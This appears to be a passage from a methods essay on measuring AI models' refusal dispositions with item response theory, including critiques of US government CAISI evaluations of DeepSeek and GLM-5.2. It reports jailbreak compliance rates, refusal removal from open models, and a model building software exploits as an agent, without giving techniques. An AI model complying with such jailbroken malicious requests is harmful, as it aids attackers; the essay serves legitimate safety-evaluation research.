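Each harmful prompt needs a closely matched benign prompt, to show how often a model treats such a text as a request, and the set should include some prompts that a model must refuse. A base model that answers the benign prompts and also complies with the must-refuse prompts recognises requests but seldom declines them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, which provides 81 models' responses to 450 prompts, is one possible source of controls. Its prompts include harmless questions that sound dangerous, as well as similar questions that are unsafe.

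The prompts should also be of moderate difficulty, so that some models in each group refuse them and others don't. Existing benchmarks often fail this requirement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page marks that benchmark as saturated. In a sample of human-labelled responses from the *SORRY-Bench* project of Xie and colleagues, eight of 31 models each responded the same way to every item. IRT cannot give such a model a finite score, because the fit keeps improving as the model's estimated disposition becomes more extreme.

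A prompt that is moderately difficult for one group may be useless for another. With *a* = 1.5, a model refuses between 20% and 80% of the time only if the prompt's difficulty is within about 0.92 of the model's disposition. That range is 0.08 to 1.92 for a tuned model at *θ* = 1 and −3.92 to −2.08 for a stripped model at *θ* = −3, so no prompt suits both. Test developers who compare children of very different ages solve this problem by linking neighbouring age groups through shared items. Researchers could likewise link the two extremes through models with intermediate refusal rates.

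Some prompts should be left out because they measure something else. The research institute Ai2 found that scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, were more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. It also separated *HarmBench*'s copyright prompts from the rest, as Stewart and colleagues had.

#### Anchors

The team should choose anchor items before comparing the groups' refusal rates. Good candidates are harmful prompts with benign twins that all three kinds of model answer about equally often. Similar answer rates on the twins make it less likely that one kind of model fails to recognise requests, which is the most obvious cause of a shared shift, but they don't prove that the harmful versions work the same way. The team could choose anchors using half of the lineages and check them on the other half.

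#### When to stop

The team would then test the levels of invariance in order, with an IRT model. The table gives a stopping rule for each step.

| Step | What must hold | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | Each kind of model treats most prompts as requests, and refusals vary within it | Stop, and report how often each response code occurs |
| Configural | The same prompts reflect the same dispositions in every kind | Stop, and report separate results for each kind |
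| Metric | Prompts have equal discrimination | Let a few prompts differ. If many do, compare models only within each kind |
| Scalar | Prompts have equal difficulty | Let a few prompts differ. If many do, compare changes within kinds but not their averages |

The cutoffs should come from simulations and be fixed in advance. One sensible option would be to apply them to the conclusion itself. For example, the team could report a difference between base and tuned models only if its direction stayed the same and its size changed by less than a quarter across all reasonable sets of anchors.

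Passing the scalar step would let the team compare average dispositions, but not necessarily raw refusal rates. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) point out in *Does strict invariance matter?* that for yes-or-no items, scalar invariance does not fully justify both comparisons, although researchers commonly believe it does. If one kind of model responds more erratically, its refusal rates move towards 50% even when its average disposition is the same.

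Comparing two individual models from different groups needs more again. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that equal scores imply equal expected dispositions only if the groups also have the same average disposition and their scores are equally reliable. Suppose a base model and a tuned model both refuse 60% of prompts, the group averages are 30% and 85%, and the reliability is 0.8. A standard formula multiplies the model's score by the reliability and the group average by the remainder:

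- Base model: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54%
- Tuned model: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 85 = 65%

Luck probably raised the base model's score, since 60% is unusually high for its group, and lowered the tuned model's, which is unusually low for its group. With a reliability of 0.98, the estimates would be 59.4% for the base model and 60.5% for the tuned model. A long test with many responses per prompt largely solves this problem.

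### Two official comparisons

The US government has published several comparisons of American and Chinese models. They avoid the hardest problems because they include only tuned models, but some of their conclusions go beyond simple counts.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past a model's training), compared with 8% for the American models. As a count of responses to fixed prompts, this is strong evidence, because an 86-point gap is far too large to be explained by ordinary judge errors or a slightly different selection of prompts.

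NIST also concludes that DeepSeek's models are "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks", but the 94% and 8% figures come from one technique. A single technique, like a single prompt, may happen to work better on one developer's models. The general claim needs results from several techniques.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a better method to test responses to malicious cybersecurity requests. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, reported the most effective, and measured compliance and detail separately. GLM-5.2's answers tended to contain less relevant detail under the best jailbreak, so the compliance rate alone could have been misleading about how much the jailbreak helped. However, CAISI did not measure usable harm. Its measure of detail counts relevant keywords, and a detailed answer can still be wrong.

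The cybersecurity test had only 30 requests. If a model complied with three of them, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 3% to 26%. Such a test can separate a model that complies with most requests from one that complies with few, but it can't rank models with similar scores.

The results also show why agent behaviour needs its own test. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cybersecurity requests in chat, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop software exploits as an agent. Tool use may not explain the difference, because the chat requests stated a malicious purpose, and CAISI suggests that the safeguards fail when a request isn't openly malicious. Whatever the reason, predicting the model's refusals as an agent from its chat score would have given the wrong answer. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, avoided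 the need for such a prediction by basing its conclusion about the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, directly on agent tasks.

CAISI did not test any versions with refusals removed. It warned that people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals, and appropriately described its results as a lower bound on how easily they could misuse the model.

The biggest obstacle to comparing the models themselves is how CAISI accessed them. It tested the American models' refusals with the developers' external safeguards switched on, including any specialised classifiers, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added safeguards. Artificial Analysis does much the same in its index, to simulate what a motivated user could do with each model.

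Comparing how often GLM-5.2 and the American models answered sensitive biology questions is a fair way to judge what people can obtain from each product. GLM-5.2 answered more often, but this doesn't show that Z.ai's training produced a weaker disposition to refuse, since the American companies' filters may account for some or all of the gap.

CAISI already has the models it needs to measure how much of the gap remains when only the models' own training can produce a refusal. To measure capabilities, it used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the external safeguards switched off and the models' own refusals intact. It could give those versions the same biology questions.
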